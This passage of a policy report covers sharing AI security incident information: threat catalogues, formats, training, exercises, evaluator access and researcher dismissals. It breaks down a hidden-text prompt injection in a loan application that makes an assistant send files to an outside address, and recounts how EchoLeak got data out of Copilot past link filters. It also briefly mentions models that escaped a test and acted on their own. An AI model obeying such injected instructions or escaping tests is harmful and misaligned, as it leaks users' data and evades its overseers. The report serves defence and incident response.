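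ATLAS is growing quickly. Version 5.0.0 contains 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies helped to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The contributors included Microsoft, JPMorganChase and HCA Healthcare, a hospital operator. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month and has published its first rapid report on an emerging incident. Users can also filter techniques by the strength of the evidence, from those that have worked only in research to those that attackers have used, so a small security team could start with the ones already used in attacks.

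### Describing an attack whose wording changes

The catalogues name techniques, but defenders also need to recognise a particular attack when its wording changes. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that analysts still mostly record injections as exact strings of text. McHugh works for the security company Preamble and proposes splitting each attack into seven components. Applied to the German bank's malicious PDF, they would look like this:

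| Component | In the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Carrier: the harmless-looking content | A loan application |
| Delivery vector: how it reaches the model | Indirectly, in a file from outside |
| Concealment | Text that a person can't see |
| Context-break: words that end the original task | Perhaps an order to ignore earlier instructions |
| Privilege escalation: how the attacker gets the model to act | Misuse of the assistant's existing permission to send files |
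| Payload: the harmful instruction | Send copies of other documents |
| Return channel: how the result gets out | A message to an outside address |

A referral letter in Kiswahili could match most of this table without sharing any words with the loan application. The Kenyan hospital would then know to look for outside files that make the assistant send documents, even if it never saw the German sentence.

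A description like this can also stop defenders from drawing too narrow a lesson. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email. According to McHugh, Copilot already removed suspicious links and restricted which servers could supply images. The attack wrote the link in a different way and sent its request through a Microsoft Teams address on the approved list. A developer who had learned only to "block images from unknown servers" would have missed this. Learning to look for any approved service that can carry data out might have helped, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

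Recording the seven components takes more judgement than copying a prompt. McHugh expects analysts to disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins, and has not tested whether they apply the labels consistently. The best evidence he cites for structured labels comes from another team, which gave GPT-5 a different taxonomy of jailbreaks and saw its detection rate rise from 65.9 to 78.0 percent. McHugh acknowledges that this result does not validate his own seven components. Because the test was on an AI model, it is also weak evidence of how much a taxonomy helps people.

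### What STIX and TAXII can carry

Security companies and agencies exchange most machine-readable warnings in STIX, a standard format for describing threats. TAXII, which also comes from the standards body OASIS, is a set of rules for sending those descriptions between computers. TAXII can deliver a warning about AI, but STIX has no predefined fields for some of the information the warning needs to include.

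| Part of the bank's warning | Place in STIX 2.1 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The outside address | An indicator | None: software can block it automatically |
| The type of attack | An attack pattern with its ATLAS number | The recipient has to use ATLAS too |
| The hidden sentence | An indicator that searches for text | Misses a reworded version |
| The model and its permissions | A software object for the name and version | No standard field for the permissions |
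| The number of attempts and successes | A free-text note | Software can't easily compare such notes |
| The recommended defence | A "course of action" | Mostly a written description |
| Who may see the warning | A data marking, such as a traffic-light label | None |

OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* defines tests of whether products can exchange attack patterns, indicators, courses of action and data markings. A product that passes can receive the bank's warning, but a person still has to read the parts written as ordinary text.

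The company dogesec, which writes about threat intelligence software, argues that STIX patterns fail for prompts because they match a literal observation. It prefers rules written for NOVA, a tool that can also compare meanings and ask a language model to judge a prompt, so the rules can recognise a reworded attack. However, a recipient needs NOVA to run them. NIST also warns that detection systems based on language models can be attacked too, and may fail in the same cases as the model they protect.

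People have wanted to adapt these formats for years. *CTI4AI* (2022) noted the need to share AI vulnerabilities and cited STIX and TAXII as existing ways to share ordinary vulnerabilities. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposed extra fields for poisoning attempts and prompt injection patterns, aligned with Cisco's framework. In August 2026, McHugh still listed a STIX extension for his components as future work.

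Nobody needs permission to create an extension, and OASIS allows private ones, for example within a group whose members trust each other. Six AI developers could therefore agree on the missing fields quickly, but organisations outside the group might receive data that their software can't interpret. A public extension would take longer to negotiate but would be more useful to banks and hospitals. It could start with only four fields: the ATLAS number, the model's permissions, and the numbers of attempts and successes.

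### "AI security" and "AI safety"

People also misunderstand each other over much more basic terms. Gekker and colleagues note that "AI security" can mean the effects of advanced AI on national security or the protection of AI systems from cyberattacks. They use the term for work that involves both AI and cybersecurity, including protecting model weights, testing whether models make cyberattacks easier and containing AI agents that may behave maliciously.

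In most engineering, safety concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate attacks. "AI safety" often covers both, because researchers use the term for models that pursue the wrong goals and for people who misuse models. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute continued to study the risk of losing control of AI. An institute's name therefore doesn't reliably show which warnings the institute wants to receive.

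Translation makes it harder to establish a common vocabulary. German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, and Kiswahili uses *usalama* for both. A German official who receives a translated request for "AI safety incidents" might reasonably include ordinary break-ins in the reply, or send the request to the wrong department.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a safety failure for OpenAI, because models had escaped a test and acted on their own, and a security incident for Hugging Face, because an intruder was in its servers. If a company sends safety failures to its researchers and security incidents to its response team, each group may see only part of such an event.

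Gekker and colleagues propose a public glossary that shows where definitions differ, workshops between research communities, and tests of whether new definitions help people understand each other. They also caution against standardising too early, since some disputes over terms reflect real disagreements about the risks. To warn others about an event, it is usually enough to describe who or what acted, which system the event affected and whether a person intended the harm. Two organisations can share that description even if they would classify the event differently.

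### A resource hub and courses for different audiences

Beginners learning about attacks on AI can easily choose bad material. Krawczyk and colleagues summarise HiddenLayer's review of public prompt injection datasets, which recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected five. A newcomer might pick one of the rejected datasets, HackAPrompt, for its size of about 602,000 samples, but it has no labels to separate attacks from harmless prompts. Another rejected dataset repackages the same material.

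Gekker and colleagues describe an "AI security resource hub" that could help people choose among tools, research and teaching material. The free collection would note what each item is good for, when it was last reviewed and whether it is out of date. It would have a short "Start here" section for developers without security training, and would link to ATLAS and other databases instead of copying them.

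The experts in their survey considered the hub the most cost-effective project. This ranking is plausible because one or a few motivated curators could start it, then add exercises and thorough reviews later if enough people used it. But the hub would become misleading if its curators left and the advice went out of date. It also would not reach people who don't know they need it. Gekker and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66 percent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37 percent had a process for checking an AI tool's security before using it.

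Courses already exist for several of the groups that need to understand these warnings:

| Audience | Programme | Length and content | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | SEC595, from the training company SANS | Six days on statistics and machine learning for security work | Mostly teaches AI as a defender's tool |
| AI researchers and engineers | AI Security Bootcamp, London, August 2025 | Four weeks on the security of AI systems | Reaches few people |
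| Data protection lawyers and technical staff | Two curricula that the EU's data protection board published in June 2025 | One on law and compliance, one on building secure AI systems | Publishing a curriculum doesn't ensure that anyone teaches it |
| Judges and court staff | UNESCO's online course on AI and the rule of law, since 2022 | Six modules on AI in courts, bias, human rights and related subjects | No module on attacks |
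| Response teams in poorer countries | A fellowship from FIRST | Help with joining the association and attending its meetings | Covers security in general |

Security staff know how to preserve logs and contain an intruder, but they need to learn why an attack on a model may work on one attempt and fail on the next. AI researchers can measure how a model behaves, but many may never have investigated a break-in. Many employers could partly close these gaps by letting the two groups work on the same incident.

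ENISA's 2022 framework describes 12 cybersecurity jobs, including incident responder and threat intelligence specialist. None is specific to AI. Adding AI skills to these jobs would probably suit most organisations better than creating a new one, because the incident responder will be the person on duty if, for example, a bank's AI assistant starts leaking files.

Judges and regulators have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and an analogy with SQL injection can mislead them. In that older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can reliably prevent it by keeping commands and data apart, but McHugh reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that current language models have no such separation built in. A judge who relied on the analogy could blame the Kenyan hospital's supplier for not installing a complete fix that didn't exist.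 It would be fairer to ask whether the supplier had limited what the assistant could do.

Officials in countries with few specialists have less time for long courses, because the same person may handle cybercrime, data breaches and AI. The FIRST fellowship suits them in that it gives them colleagues abroad to ask for help. A short course could then cover the few tasks they can't delegate, such as recording an attack, testing it safely and telling local hospitals.

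### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do. CISA held two about AI in 2024, through a programme in which it plans cyber defence with companies and foreign partners. In June, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a security incident involving AI. In September, participants met at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco to work through an attack on an AI system in the financial sector.

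The exercises helped produce CISA's AI playbook of January 2025. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) reports that about 150 AI specialists from government and industry contributed to the 33-page document. Its checklist covers what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users were affected. But the playbook doesn't show whether a participant who discovers an attack would now send a warning any faster, and there seem to be no public figures on this.

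Larger exercises mostly test the defence of ordinary networks. ENISA's Cyber Europe in June 2024 brought together more than 1,000 experts to respond to simulated attacks on energy companies. Locked Shields, run by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, involved about 4,000 people from 41 countries in May 2025. Teams defended a fictional country's systems against live attacks and also handled legal questions and the press. The organisers could easily add an AI assistant that reads a poisoned document, and the teams would then have to warn each other about it.

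More recent work by MITRE lets organisations practise on an actual model. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate an attacker, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Users can choose which model to test. In May 2026 MITRE planned to publish the first code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automated attack simulations.

Such scripts test whether a defence works. Organisers can use a tabletop exercise to check whether people know whom to call and what they may tell them. An exercise for the malicious PDF would need both. The German bank could try the hidden sentence on a copy of its assistant. Its lawyers, the developer and a hospital could then try to pass on a warning. The organisers would record how long each step took, what the lawyers removed and whether the hospital could still recognise the attack. They could repeat the exercise six months later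 to see whether anything had improved.

### Does training improve defence?

Public evidence on AI security training consists mainly of attendance figures and lists of course topics. No published experiments seem to compare trained and untrained organisations on how well they stop attacks on AI or how often they later share warnings. The number of specialists who contributed to CISA's playbook, roughly 150, is a measure of interest.

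Research on ordinary security training gives reason to be cautious about what training can achieve. In an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at a Swiss-based company found that training people immediately after they clicked on a simulated phishing link did not make them more resistant to phishing, and may have made them less so.

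But the same Swiss study found that employees were good at reporting suspicious emails with a button that made it easy, and that their combined reports could reveal a new campaign quickly. This is encouraging for AI, because the German bank's employees may not be able to prevent prompt injection but could report that an assistant has done something odd.

These results may not apply to specialists who spend weeks learning to test models, because investigating an incident is a different task from recognising a deceptive email during a busy day. The studies are stronger evidence against relying on a short annual course for all staff, which is probably the cheapest AI training and so the kind most organisations will buy.

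A government could get better evidence about the effects of training at little extra cost. If it can train staff at only 50 of 100 hospitals this year, it could choose the 50 by lottery and later send all 100 the same harmless test warning. It could then compare how many hospitals in each group found the system the warning described, to measure the effect on defence, and how many told another hospital, to measure the effect on sharing.

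### Secondments and security clearances

Someone who has worked in another organisation knows things that a general skills course doesn't teach, such as which team has the logs and which lawyer can approve a warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a scheme called Industry 100, which brings in security-cleared company employees part-time while their employers continue to pay them. An AI developer's employee in such a scheme could explain to officials why a prompt works, and officials could explain what information they need to find the attacker.

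The American rules make exchanges with AI companies harder. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, other non-profits and state governments, but not from for-profit companies. An agency could therefore borrow a researcher from METR, which is a non-profit, but would need another legal route to borrow one from Anthropic. Someone seconded from a developer might also see a competitor's secrets. The agency could keep them away from competitors' files, but this would make the exchange less useful.

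To receive classified warnings, a company needs a facility clearance and its employees need personal clearances, so exchanging staff is not enough. Gekker and colleagues explain that investigators look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media. The investigators are trying to find people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or pressure. North Koreans have already obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

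Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could either extend full clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or run only selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Selected checks would help a developer protect its model weights and might let it include more foreign staff. But they would not by themselves allow anyone to read a classified report about poisoned code repositories.

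Strict vetting can also reduce sharing inside a company. Gekker and colleagues warn that it can slow research, drive away good people and leave one person as the only source of essential knowledge. A developer could limit these effects by reserving the deepest checks for people who handle weights or classified reports and letting the rest of the security team work with edited warnings.

### Outside evaluators inside AI developers

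In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners US regulators place inside large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

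| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Limits | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information and requests for delay |

Evaluators with this kind of access can learn about failed attacks, ignored alarms and unreleased models that outsiders never see. METR and Redwood Research could examine only part of the activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion. A resident evaluator might have known about the unusual behaviour in May if the agreed work included monitoring internal tests.

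The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because examiners work for a public authority that can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to criticise it. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval makes such hesitation less likely.

METR now works inside two competing developers, so it could discover that the same jailbreak works on both companies' unreleased models. Like a government institute with confidential test results, it might not be allowed to tell either company about the other's model. Evaluators' agreements with developers could let them describe an attack without naming the affected company, though the recipient might still guess which company it was.

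Redactions matter more to other developers than to the public, because developers may need the prompt that a public report omits. A confidential version would serve affected companies better than a longer public report, and they could receive it before any publication delay ended.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Contact with outside evaluators also depends on what a company's employees believe they may say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

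The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

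The public accounts don't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish an employee who discloses secrets, even to an evaluator it trusts, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to stop unwelcome criticism. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI had treated similar cases the same way.

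Whatever the reason, other employees may now ask a lawyer before they answer an evaluator's question. That could delay a warning or keep it from leaving the company. OpenAI's agreements with the four assessors, which came about five weeks later, could reduce this uncertainty if employees know which subjects the agreements cover, whom they may talk to directly and that the company will not punish them for an honest answer.
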